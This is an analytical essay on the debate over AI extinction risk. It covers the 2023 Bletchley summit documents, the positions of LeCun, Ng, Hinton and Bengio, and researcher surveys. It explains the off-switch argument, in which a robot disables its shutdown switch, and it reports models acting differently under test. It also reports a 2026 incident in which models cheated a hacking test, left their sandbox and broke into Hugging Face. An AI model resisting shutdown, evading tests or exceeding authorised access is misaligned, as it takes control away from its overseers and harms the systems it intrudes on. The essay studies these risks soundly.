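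Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if somebody switches it off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing, and that there is a 5 per cent chance of somebody switching it off on the way. It can disable the switch first, but the delay lowers its score by 0.01.

- If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95.
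- If it disables the switch, its expected score is 0.99.

A robot that maximises its score will disable its off switch even if it has no fear of death and no wish to rule anybody. Examples about orangutans and politicians do not refute this argument, because it does not depend on such a wish.

The argument applies to a system that plans ahead, accounts for the possibility of being switched off and chooses whatever action scores best. A chatbot that answers one question at a time may do none of this. The argument also shows only that resisting people can be useful. Whether a system will resist depends on its other goals, how capable it is and how easily people could stop it.

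LeCun's own design is closer to the coffee robot than the chatbots of 2023 were, because it works by predicting the results of possible actions and choosing those that best meet its objectives. He also planned to build in basic drives. In the 2022 paper, he suggested that a robot could have equivalents of pain, hunger and instinctive fear, to protect it from damage and from running out of power, and that an agent might find it rewarding to influence the world. He proposed friendlier drives as well, such as finding people's pain unpleasant. These drives make sense for a robot meant to look after itself and learn quickly, but they mean that the design could include drives to stay intact and influence the world even if it did not include a drive to dominate.

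### Objectives and guardrails

LeCun's answer to the coffee robot is to change what it is trying to achieve. In his design, the machine plans in a loop:

1. It forms a picture of the current state of the world.
2. It proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A "world model", a kind of internal simulator, predicts what would happen.
4. A cost module scores the predicted states, with a high cost for bad ones.
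5. The machine revises the actions to lower the cost, carries out the first of them, and starts again.

At MIT, LeCun divided the costs into a task objective, which measures how far the machine is from its goal, and guardrail objectives, which keep it safe and which nobody can change. The guardrails apply to every predicted intermediate state as well as the final one, so a plan that fetched coffee but injured someone on the way would score badly. He compared writing these objectives to making laws, which people already do for companies and other bodies more powerful than any individual.

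In the coffee example, any penalty above 0.04 for disabling the switch would make the robot leave it alone. This is an advantage over a chatbot, whose behaviour developers shape by training and cannot write down. But the penalty covers only the actions its designers thought of. A robot penalised for disabling the switch might still lock the door to the room containing it. Bengio told Griffiths that research in economics and machine learning suggested it was very hard to ask a machine for what people intend, and that a small mismatch could grow. The comparison with law does not remove this worry, since companies with good lawyers are skilled at finding loopholes.

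Some of the difficulties are visible in the mathematics of the 2022 paper. The total cost of a state *s* is

C(*s*) = Σ *u*ᵢ ICᵢ(*s*) + Σ *v*ⱼ TCⱼ(*s*)

The ICᵢ are built-in costs that do not change, the TCⱼ are learned estimates of future costs, and *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are weights. In this sum, a large enough gain on one term can outweigh a penalty on another, unless the designers make the penalty overwhelming. A module called the configurator adjusts the weights to suit the task, so it could in principle reduce a built-in cost's weight to almost nothing. LeCun described the configurator as the most mysterious part of the proposal. The guardrails also depend on accurate predictions, because an injury the machine fails to predict adds nothing to the total cost. LeCun listed planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve.

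None of this shows that the design would fail. LeCun told Griffiths that he had not built it, "so we don't know if it works", but a moment later he said that he had a solution and was not worried. The evidence supports his first remark better than his second.

LeCun also argued in the same lecture that the basic models behind everyone's AI assistants must be open, which creates a further problem. A person who has downloaded a model can alter guardrails that the model itself cannot, just as people can train the safeguards out of today's open-weight models. LeCun expected the "Good Guys' AI police" to deal with the results.

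### Turbojets, off switches and competition

LeCun thought people feared human-level AI partly because they could not imagine how to make something safe before anyone had invented it. At a press event in Paris, reported by Taylor (2023) in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, he said that asking how to make such AI safe in 2023 was like asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. He also rejected the idea that superhuman AI might emerge by itself. He said people would have to build it deliberately, starting with systems much less intelligent than themselves and testing them in a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment. The AI would run in a data centre where people could switch it off, and they would not go ahead with a system they found unsafe.

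He was right that AI is not a natural force, but people can build something without specifying everything it does. Developers choose the training data and method, then find out what the model has learned. LeCun acknowledged to Griffiths that very large models had properties that were "somewhat unexpected", though he did not find them very surprising. Bengio put more emphasis on the difference between AI and earlier tools, which could not think for themselves.

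The turbojet comparison also leaves out how aircraft became safe. Engineers learned from crashes that each killed a limited number of people, and an engine behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. An AI model may behave differently during a test, and Bengio's 2026 report found that models have become more likely to recognise one. LeCun's stated method for solving the problem is trial and error, which works as long as people can survive the errors and learn from the trials.

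An off switch is a good safeguard for a model in one company's data centre, but a much weaker one for an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied, because no single switch can shut down every copy.

LeCun cited nuclear-powered cars and rockets as an example of how people would stop developing a dangerous technology. Engineers took them seriously in the 1950s, then gave them up because they were too dangerous. Nuclear weapons are a counterexample. Governments knew the weapons were dangerous but built them anyway because they feared a rival would have them first, a motive that drivers did not have for wanting nuclear cars.

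Tegmark thought AI was more like the weapons. He told Griffiths that researchers had long advised against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to write code, and that commercial pressure had led companies to do both. He expected this pressure to continue. A company with a human chief executive would lose to one that let an AI decide, and armies and governments would face the same competition, until people had handed over control without any machine seizing it. Guardrails would not help much, because each machine could be doing exactly what its owner wanted. Mitchell replied that she saw no evidence that AI would become capable and autonomous enough in the near future to replace people so completely.

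Hinton was more pessimistic about remedies, saying at MIT in May 2023, "I'm not sure there is a solution," as quoted in AP's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*.

### Ng's demand for a concrete path

Ng put less weight on how machines work and objected mainly that nobody had explained to him how extinction would happen. In June 2023, he wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, but that he respected Hinton and Bengio and would speak to people who disagreed with him. His Halloween letter in The Batch, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, described what they had told him. Some feared that a bad actor would use AI to make a biological weapon, and others that AI would wipe people out inadvertently, much as people had done to other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific".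 He wrote that he could not prove them wrong, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth would not attract hostile aliens.

He had a point, because "nobody can rule it out" is true of countless disasters, and a government cannot prepare for all of them. But the comparison with aliens is partly unfair, because nobody has seen any aliens, while several companies are trying to build superhuman AI and LeCun himself expected somebody to succeed. People also cannot always describe in advance how a more capable opponent would beat them. Bengio accepted that there were many scenarios and that people could disagree about the details, but he thought the general danger lay in creating very powerful entities that people might misuse or lose control of.

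An essay in Noema, also sceptical, made the demand for specifics more useful. It argued that any route to extinction by a rogue AI would have to pass certain checkpoints, which would act as warning signs. This replaces a claim that nobody can disprove with smaller ones that people can check. The approach works less well if a system conceals what it can do or passes several checkpoints in quick succession.

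Ng then ran a small experiment, which he described in December 2023 in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*. He gave GPT-4 access to a function that would supposedly start a global nuclear war. He told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and pointed out that humans were the biggest cause of them. He tried many versions of the prompt, but GPT-4 never called the function, instead choosing options such as a publicity campaign. Ng concluded that the probability of a misaligned AI accidentally wiping people out while pursuing an innocent but poorly specified goal was "vanishingly small".

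The experiment is decent evidence that GPT-4 did not interpret instructions as absurdly literally as the machines in some older thought experiments, but it cannot support the conclusion he drew from it. Even 100 independent attempts with no launches would be compatible with a true launch rate of up to about 3 per cent. The dangerous option was also plainly labelled, and GPT-4 was much less capable than the systems that worried Hinton.

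### Agents that left their test environment

By 2026 there was better evidence of how capable systems pursue a narrow goal. The intrusion at Hugging Face that July began when OpenAI's models looked for a way to cheat in a hacking test.

The incident counts against some of the reassurances of 2023. LeCun had relied on sandboxes, but the one used in this test failed to contain the models. Ng had written that models knew their default was to obey the law and avoid harm, yet these models broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. They had been set a hacking test, so their situation differed from an ordinary chatbot's, but nobody had asked them to attack the company. The case also looks like a small-scale example of Bengio's instrumental subgoals, since the models sought unauthorized access to help them complete the task.

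The incident also falls far short of extinction. The models did limited damage, and people found the intrusion and investigated it, with the help of another AI model, much as LeCun had predicted defenders would. Breaking into one company does not show that a system could resist a determined effort to shut it down, or that it would try to. To cause human extinction, a system would also need the means to kill people on an enormous scale, and nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability of extinction from a count of such incidents. The case does show that a system can act outside its authority without any wish to dominate, which is the step in the argument that LeCun most often dismissed.

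Mitchell gave a good reason in 2023 to check stories like this closely. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA and lied to him. She looked into it and told Griffiths that a person had guided the model with prompts and typed everything in, and that GPT-4 could not access the web. The 2026 intrusion is harder to dismiss, because both companies involved confirmed that the models had done it.

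### Misuse and biological weapons

The sceptics took misuse more seriously than rogue machines. Mitchell thought misuse was the only plausible scenario, and Ng called it the main one that deserved more study. Bengio considered it "almost certain" that once AI smarter than people was widely available, somebody would, through malice or misunderstanding, direct it in a way that could lead to catastrophe.

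LeCun answered that good people will have more powerful AI because they are more numerous and better funded. He pointed to social media companies, which already use AI to find and remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. This argument works best where defenders can act as fast as attackers and undo the damage, as when a platform deletes a post within seconds. It is weaker for a virus that is already spreading, because nobody can delete it. Mitchell relied instead on the many layers of institutions and technology that protect a complex society from sudden shocks. Those layers do offer protection, but it is uncertain how much they would offer against a deliberately designed disease.

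Ng made a more exact argument with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a tool speeds up a share *p* of a job by a factor *k*, the effort that remains is

(1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *k*

A biological attack requires planning, experiments, manufacture and release. If one stage took 10 per cent of the effort and AI made it instantaneous, 90 per cent would remain. As of December 2023, Ng had seen no evidence that AI helped much with the whole process.

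The formula measures effort, but a lack of expertise may be what stops an attacker. If an attacker has the money and patience for nine-tenths of the work but lacks the expertise for the rest, help with that tenth makes the difference between failure and success. The calculation also changes if AI helps with every stage. Ng partly allowed for this. He wrote that if AI revealed specialised knowledge that was otherwise hard to get, there would be a case for keeping that knowledge out of the training data. He also favoured stricter customer screening by companies that make biological organisms. His condition is closer to being met than it was in 2023, since several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. It is still unknown whether AI has made a successful attack much more likely.

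### Where the disputants stood in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta, so his views are no longer tied to that company's interests, but they have not softened. In May 2026 he told Axios that there was "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*). He called AI "just another set of tools" and complained that some high-school students were depressed because they had read that it would take their jobs and cause human extinction.

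He was talking mainly about employment, and he may well be right about the next few years. But the remark is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2023 about machines surpassing people in every domain, which no earlier tool has done. The two statements are consistent if he thinks that such machines are still far off and will not be developed from language models, as he has argued since at least 2022. In the autumn of 2023 he said that human-like AI still needed several "conceptual breakthroughs" and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "consistently over-optimistic", according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. The progress of language models since then has weakened his position on what they can do, but it has not settled whether they can reach human-level intelligence without a new idea.

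In August 2026, Ng was still accusing large laboratories of fear-mongering, while that year's international report, which Bengio led and Hinton advised on, treated misuse and loss of control as matters for serious study. The two sides still disagreed after three years of much stronger models, partly because each could fit the new evidence into its existing view. Bengio sees a model that breaks out of a test as an early sign of a problem that will grow with capability, while someone who agrees with LeCun can see it as a badly built product that engineers need to fix.

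### What a dispute among famous scientists can show

Hinton and Ng discussed the disagreement in June 2023 and concluded that AI researchers needed to reach a consensus like climate scientists' consensus on climate change, according to Analytics India Magazine. This implies that both thought AI researchers did not yet have one.

LeCun's and Ng's objections were specific enough to examine, and some were good. Even if no one else had agreed with them, nobody who had read the objections could honestly claim that every leading researcher considered extinction a serious risk, or that the case for it was beyond dispute.

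A debate does not show how common each view is. The Munk Debates put two people on each side of the stage in Toronto, and would have done so whether the field was evenly split or divided 95 to 5. Newspapers that quoted LeCun against Hinton created the same appearance of balance. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng cited the researcher Chris Manning, who believed that a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community did not share the fears of the louder people who talked about existential risk. Manning knew the field well and may have been right, but only a survey could establish what the quiet researchers thought.

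## What the summit's own record says about expert agreement

British officials had to describe this dispute themselves, in the speeches and papers they wrote for the summit. A reader could take three different claims from those texts:

1. Governments agree that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm.
2. Experts agree that AI threatens humanity with extinction.
3. Experts agree that the question of extinction is open.

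The British government secured the first at Bletchley. It never claimed the second, although Sunak gave a lot of weight to experts who feared extinction. The third is harder to establish, because people can disagree about a question without any of them thinking it open. For example, one scientist may be sure that extinction will never happen and another sure that it will. Officials mostly recorded disagreement of this kind, and only occasionally a shared admission that nobody knew.

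### The case for acting without a consensus

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given six days before the summit, Sunak (2023) quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction and credited it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts. But he told people not to lose sleep over the risk, and said that there was a "real debate" about it and that some experts thought it would never happen. He described a complete loss of control as a risk only in "the most unlikely but extreme cases".

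Sunak argued for acting anyway because the consequences could be so serious. This is an argument about expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure), the expected loss in a world of 8 billion people would be about 8 million lives. That could be reason enough for a government to fund research even if most experts thought extinction very unlikely, so Sunak did not need the experts to agree.

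He needed some reason to treat the danger as credible, because otherwise the same argument would justify preparing for Ng's hostile aliens. He gave the reason that so many of the biggest AI developers had warned of the danger themselves.

His own officials had just given a reason to discount what developers said. In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, the UK Government Office for Science wrote that many experts who expected artificial general intelligence soon had a commercial interest in it. The officials thought companies' need for investors and users was "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures". They were writing only about claims of rapid progress, but some of the executives who made those claims also warned of extinction. Ng had published a similar complaint in his newsletter that week.

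Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, raised a different objection to the reasoning in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). He said extrapolation was so inexact that its results were often no better than random, and doubted that people could gain much by thinking about long-term risks. This is a fair warning against precise forecasts of catastrophe, but it applies equally to confident forecasts of safety, and Sunak's argument did not depend on a precise forecast.

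Newspaper readers could easily have missed Sunak's qualifications. The headline of The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) attributed the warning to Sunak himself. It also changed the meaning, because the Center's signatories had asked governments to give extinction risk a similar priority to pandemics and nuclear war, not claimed that the dangers were equally large.

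### Whom officials cited on each side

The annex accompanied a longer UK government discussion paper, *Frontier AI*. *Frontier AI* described loss of control as "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". It said that many experts thought it very unlikely, while many others thought it a real possibility that could be permanent and catastrophic. It also acknowledged that it concentrated on the evidence for risks, although some experts considered some of those risks overstated.

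The footnotes to the passage on loss of control are less balanced than the text. For the worried side, officials cited Hinton and Bengio, whom they called the two most highly cited computer scientists of all time. They also cited the extinction statement, whose signatories included the heads of three leading companies and more than 100 AI professors. For the sceptical side, they cited one article, in which Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argued that talk of the end of humanity distracted from the harm AI was already doing.

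Bender and Hanna made an important argument, but LeCun and Ng made a different one. Because these footnotes didn't cite LeCun, anyone who checked them would have thought that eminent computer scientists disagreed only with critics of the industry. Citing him would have shown that winners of the same Turing Award also disagreed with each other.

Officials consulted more than 50 experts for the annex between April and September 2023. The experts' estimates of when somebody would first build artificial general intelligence ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some did not think it possible. Some expected developers to get there by giving existing designs more computing power and data, while others thought, as LeCun did, that they would need significant advances in model design.

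The officials concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat, though many experts considered one highly unlikely. They described the debate as "loud and contentious" and did not expect anyone to resolve it soon. They found more agreement about which capabilities would be the most dangerous, such as evading shutdown, behaving differently in training than in real use, and self-improvement. Experts can agree on what to test for while disagreeing about whether a model will ever fail the test, and this kind of agreement was probably more useful to a government about to set up a testing institute.

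The UK government said the discussion paper did not represent its policy. Eight outside reviewers commented on the paper, including Bengio, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Arvind Narayanan, whose name appears among the displayed signatories of the joint statement. Because the reviewers only commented, their names do not count as endorsements.

### What governments agreed to

Sunak had said in his speech that people did not yet share an understanding of the risks, and that he would push for the first international statement about them. The attending countries agreed on one on the first day, and the UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

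In the Bletchley Declaration, governments recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making other risks such as disinformation worse. The closest they came to mentioning loss of control was the phrase "unintended issues of control". The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

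A cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals would be catastrophic, so a minister could sign the Declaration while believing that extinction was impossible. Signing also committed governments to little. They promised to cooperate "as appropriate" and accepted that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances. This helps explain how China and the United States could both agree to the text, and it makes their agreement limited evidence of their views.

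The governments made no claim about what scientists believed. The first item on their agenda for future work was to identify shared risks and build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of them, which suggests they did not think scientists had already provided one.

Some reporters described the agreement more strongly. In *AI Safety Summit 2023*, the technology news site Silicon UK wrote that the countries had agreed AI posed a potentially catastrophic risk "to humanity". The governments had not written "to humanity", and adding it brings a broad warning about catastrophic harm much closer to a warning about extinction.

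British officials were less careful in their summary of the whole summit, published on 2 November. They called the Declaration a landmark agreement "recognising a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". This was a diplomatic consensus among the countries that signed. But they also wrote that participants had agreed on the urgency of "establishing a shared international consensus" on what frontier AI could do and how dangerous it was. The two statements are compatible if the governments agreed that there were risks worth studying but still had to find out how serious those risks were.

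In the same summary, officials wrote that participants had recognised harm from misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". The participants included scientists, company executives and campaigners as well as ministers, so this sentence is the nearest the official record comes to claiming that the experts in the room agreed about loss of control. It seems too strong given what officials reported elsewhere, including, soon afterwards in the summary, "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised".

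### Disagreement inside the summit

Britain hosted the summit, and its technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told attendees at the start that there was a "significant debate" about whether, how and when the risks would materialise (*Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*). She expected them to argue about it for the next two days.

Ian Hogarth, who led the government's AI taskforce, gave the clearest statement of the third proposition by anyone who helped to run the summit. He was worried that AI would advance faster than people's ability to protect themselves, and he said some experts feared catastrophe. But Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reports that he also described "a wide range of beliefs in this room" about how certain and severe the risks were. He said nobody there knew for sure whether the next increases in computing power would lead to new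 capabilities or new harm.

According to Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit*, technology leaders and academics inside Bletchley Park disagreed over whether to prioritise immediate harms such as discrimination over fears for human civilisation. Some openly worried that "doomers" would dominate the meeting.

The discussion that bore most directly on extinction was Roundtable 3, on loss of control, which Singapore's communications minister Josephine Teo chaired. The UK government published the main points that evening's readers could compare with its own earlier papers. They can be set out in four steps:

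- Existing models did not pose an existential risk. They needed human prompting and generally failed when asked to plan towards a goal over time.
- Future models would probably improve in these respects.
- It was unclear whether anyone could ever develop systems that would substantially evade human control.
- Nobody had enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, and the question was "an active discussion among AI researchers".

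Bengio could have accepted all four, since he did not consider GPT-4 dangerous by itself. LeCun could have accepted the first two and perhaps the others, though he was much more confident that AI could be controlled than the wording suggests. The summary also raises the possibility of restricting or even pausing some frontier development while research continues. Its case for precaution, like the one in Sunak's speech, rests on an open question rather than on agreement that disaster is likely.

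Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired Roundtable 8, which discussed what scientists should do. Its summary begins, "Current models are not the answer." It calls for research on new architectures designed to be safe from the start, with off switches that nobody could remove, and describes "epistemic modesty" as crucial because so much was uncertain.

LeCun had been calling for a new architecture since 2022 and had said that scaled-up chatbots would be unsafe. Researchers who feared losing control of AI also wanted systems that were safe by design. Neither camp, therefore, trusted the language models of 2023 as a basis for much more powerful machines, though their argument on X had largely hidden this agreement. The two camps disagreed about whether a safe replacement would be easy to build and whether companies would wait for it.

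The table compares how the main documents treat the three propositions.

| Document | Governments agree on serious or catastrophic harm | Experts agree that AI threatens extinction | Experts are divided or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper and annex | Not claimed | Not claimed | Yes, explicitly |
| Sunak's speech | Not yet; he wanted a statement | Not claimed, but he quoted experts who feared it | Yes, explicitly |
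| Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Not claimed | Not addressed |
| Roundtable 3 | Not claimed | Not claimed | Yes, explicitly |
| Chair's summary | Yes, as a "shared consensus" on risks | Not claimed, but loss of control appears as "pressing" | Only on which risks come first |

The more official the summit's documents were, the less they included about expert disagreement. Neither the Declaration nor the chair's summary mentions that many experts considered an existential threat highly unlikely.

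### How officials wrote the summaries

British officials published the roundtable summaries on behalf of the summit's chair after discussing the points with the person who had chaired each session. The summaries are not minutes, and they name no speakers except the session chairs and record no votes. The sessions were closed to the press, as DW reported in *AI: Doomers and tech bosses at odds at Bletchley Park summit*, so outsiders cannot check the summaries against a transcript.

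The key sentence from Roundtable 3, that there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat, is almost identical to one in the annex, which officials had written before the summit. Both contain the phrase "if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". Perhaps participants had read the annex and agreed with its conclusion, or perhaps an official used a familiar sentence to summarize a messier conversation. Either way, the sentence is weak evidence of what the researchers in that room independently thought.

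The sentence after it had changed. In the annex, officials had noted that many experts considered an existential threat highly unlikely. In the roundtable summary, this became a neutral statement that researchers were actively discussing the question. "Active discussion" could describe an even split or a small minority arguing with everyone else, so the new wording conveyed less about the balance of opinion.

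The wording on democracy also became weaker. The summary of Roundtable 4, on the effects of AI on society, describes existing risks as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". In the chair's summary the next day, officials referred to suggestions that such risks might pose an "urgent threat". The chair's summary left out "existential", the most alarming term in the debate, which the roundtable summary had applied to harms that critics accused the summit of neglecting.

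The published points from Roundtable 6, on national policy, omit two of its advertised topics, licensing and approaches to open-source models, which were the policies that most worried LeCun and Ng. The points cover the balance between regulation and innovation, the need for shared standards and the digital divide. The participants may have run out of time, or they may have disagreed so much that the officials found no common view to report.

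These documents are good evidence of what governments were willing to sign and what British officials wanted on the public record. They are also good evidence that disagreement existed, because hosts who want a successful summit have little reason to invent it. They are poor evidence of how strong the disagreement was, who took which side, or how many scientists were on each side.

### Open models in the official record

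The joint statement's signatories attacked the idea that tight proprietary control was the only way to protect society, a position British officials had not taken. In their discussion paper, the officials raised concerns that released copies could not be recalled and that their safeguards could be removed, but they also called open release "essential" for innovation and for wider AI safety research. They noted that a programming interface might make misuse easier in one respect, because it could take less skill to use than a downloaded model.

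The annex is similarly balanced. Open models would increase the risk of misuse and greatly increase the number of people a regulator had to deal with, but they would also let more developers look for faults and biases. The officials also saw risks in relying on a few closed models, and added that these might be worse if the developers of those models had "disproportionate influence over their regulation". LeCun made a similar point, much more angrily, on X a few days later.

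Officials also imagined five futures for 2030. In one, open-source developers combine several systems into highly capable agents, and terrorists start trying to use them to make biological weapons. In another, a large company sells a closed system that may be able to bypass its own safety measures. The exercise included catastrophic dangers from both open and closed systems, but it was not a forecast and cannot show which danger is greater.

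Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led Roundtable 2, on unpredictable advances in capability. Its summary acknowledges that open models help with transparency and research, but calls for "particular concern" about misuse, because release is irreversible, and for an open discussion of the risks and benefits. Participants in Roundtable 8 wanted scientists to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and thought the size of the model mattered. The summit chair's summary reports only that there was a debate about the possible safety risks of open models and their possible benefits for innovation, transparency and safety techniques.

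Officials listed that debate among more ambitious policies for later summits. The same list includes a proposal to presume that certain models are dangerous until proven safe. This would have put the burden of proof on developers, which could have been very hard on open models. But unnamed participants suggested it, and no government adopted it at Bletchley.

Meta and Mistral, which both develop open-weight models, did accept a more modest check. They joined the companies that agreed to let government agencies test their next models before and after deployment, according to Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. Ten countries and the EU also took part. For an open-weight model, testing before release matters far more than testing afterward. The companies' agreement was voluntary, but it shows that they could defend open release and still accept outside testing.

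### Which signatories took part

The clearest case is Marietje Schaake, who signed the joint statement. The organisers had her chair Roundtable 4, one of the four discussions of risk, as a representative of Stanford's Cyber Policy Institute. The published points from her session put democracy and equality first.

The official list does not show whether most other signatories attended, because it names organisations and no individuals. Besides the advocates of open models mentioned earlier, it includes the AI Now Institute, Mila, Columbia University and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, each linked to at least one displayed signatory. These links show that the organisers had invited institutions where support for openness was common.

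This uncertainty applies to several of the best-known names. Nick Clegg represented Meta, according to Silicon UK, but Meta may also have sent LeCun. Mistral attended, so its co-founder Arthur Mensch plausibly did too. The Institute for Advanced Study, where Alondra Nelson is a professor, is on the attendee list. France was represented, and Jean-Noël Barrot's government accepted the Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm whether or not he attended. Ng's AI Fund is not on the list.

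The mix of attendees was not a representative sample of expert opinion. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the summit, said the venue was small and the meeting tightly focused. He wanted roughly equal groups of ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society representatives. Choosing guests this way can ensure that organisers hear several views, but the proportions reflect whom they invited. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a largely favourable reflection on the event, found that a wide range of expert views was represented.

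Dissent came from both inside and outside the summit, though not always on the same subject. The published record shows that people inside disagreed about priorities and open models. LeCun, Ng and the civil society groups argued in public, where they could accuse companies of lobbying or the government of ignoring workers. There is less direct evidence that anyone inside defended Ng's view that extinction was barely worth worrying about. The reference to an active discussion suggests that somebody did, but the sessions were closed and the summaries did not attribute views, so it is impossible to say who.

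### Bengio and the State of the Science report

In his October speech, Sunak had proposed that a global panel of experts, nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, publish a report on the state of AI science. He modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which he said had been set up to reach an international scientific consensus. By choosing that model, he effectively conceded that AI had no such consensus yet.

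The plan that emerged on 2 November was somewhat different. The British technology department commissioned Bengio to chair the group that would write the report. A diverse set of leading academics would support him, and representatives of the participating countries would sit on an advisory panel. All the countries present welcomed the plan. In its summaries of the second day, the UK government called the report "an important first step". Ministers chaired that day's discussions and singled out disinformation, especially around elections, as a danger.

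A sceptic had reason to worry that the government, by choosing Bengio as chair, had asked one side to describe the dispute. Bengio had signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, and had co-written the October policy paper only nine days before the announcement. The government's own discussion paper, which he had helped to review, had cited him as a leading example of an expert who feared loss of control. A chair can influence who writes each chapter, which studies they include and how they word the summary.

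In Bengio's favour, few scientists of his standing had no opinion by November 2023, and choosing LeCun would have raised the further problem that Meta employed him. Readers also knew Bengio's position and could look for its influence. The advisory panel gave governments a way to object, but ministers had no particular reason to nominate sceptics, and advisers could not make the writing group change its text. Appointing a second chair with the opposite view would have better answered the objection to Bengio, though the report might have been slower and vaguer.

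The comparison with climate science has another weakness, whoever is chair. Climate scientists can check their models against a long record of temperatures, but experts on extinction risk disagree about systems that nobody has built, so a panel can describe their disagreement accurately without being able to resolve it. The fairest way to judge Bengio's work is therefore by whether it kept the experts' disagreement in.

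Three signatories of the joint statement advised on the 2026 edition of the report, so they evidently did not think that Bengio's views disqualified the project. That is reassuring about participation, but their involvement does not prove a consensus on extinction, just as the reviewers' names did not in 2023.

The question Roundtable 3 left open was still unresolved more than two years later. In a briefing that cites research from December 2025, the House of Lords Library noted that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving, but that it was unknown how fast they would advance or whether AI systems would use them. Experts also disagreed about when, if ever, loss of control would become a significant risk.

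## Surveys of what AI researchers believe

LeCun, like Manning, thought most of the field agreed with him. The Decoder reported that during the row on X he claimed the majority of academics supported open AI research and development, with Hinton, Bengio and Russell as notable exceptions. Earlier in 2023 he had written that almost everyone thought making superhuman AI safe was "eminently doable". One claim is about openness and the other about safety, so a researcher could accept either and reject the other.

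People who warned of extinction appealed more often to the eminence of the experts who agreed with them than to the number who did. The Center for AI Safety publicised its most famous signatories, and British officials pointed out how often other scientists cited Hinton and Bengio. Campaigners were still doing this in 2026, when the non-profit Palisade Research released filmed interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade acknowledged that it had found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff were overrepresented among them.

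### The survey of October 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers up to that time closed eight days before the summit opened. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and her colleagues ran it from 5 to 24 October 2023. They wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15 per cent took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 respondents. A peer-reviewed version with the same title (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) appeared in October 2025.

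The researchers asked about extinction in four ways. They gave each respondent one of three direct questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who expected people to survive under the permanent control of machines could therefore also give a high number. Almost all respondents also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100 per cent probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

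| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The mean answers were higher than the medians. For the first question the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and for the last it was 9 per cent.

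### How both sides could quote the same numbers

A sceptic could accurately report that most researchers thought extinction unlikely. At least half of those who answered the first question gave a probability of 5 per cent or less, and 53 per cent gave less than 10. On the broader question, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues also asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research. Fifty-five per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", which is close to what LeCun and Ng had argued.

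Someone on the other side could report, just as accurately, that nearly half of researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction or something comparable. Even the median of 5 per cent is high for an event this severe, and it is 50 times the 1-in-1,000 chance used earlier to illustrate Sunak's case for acting without a consensus.

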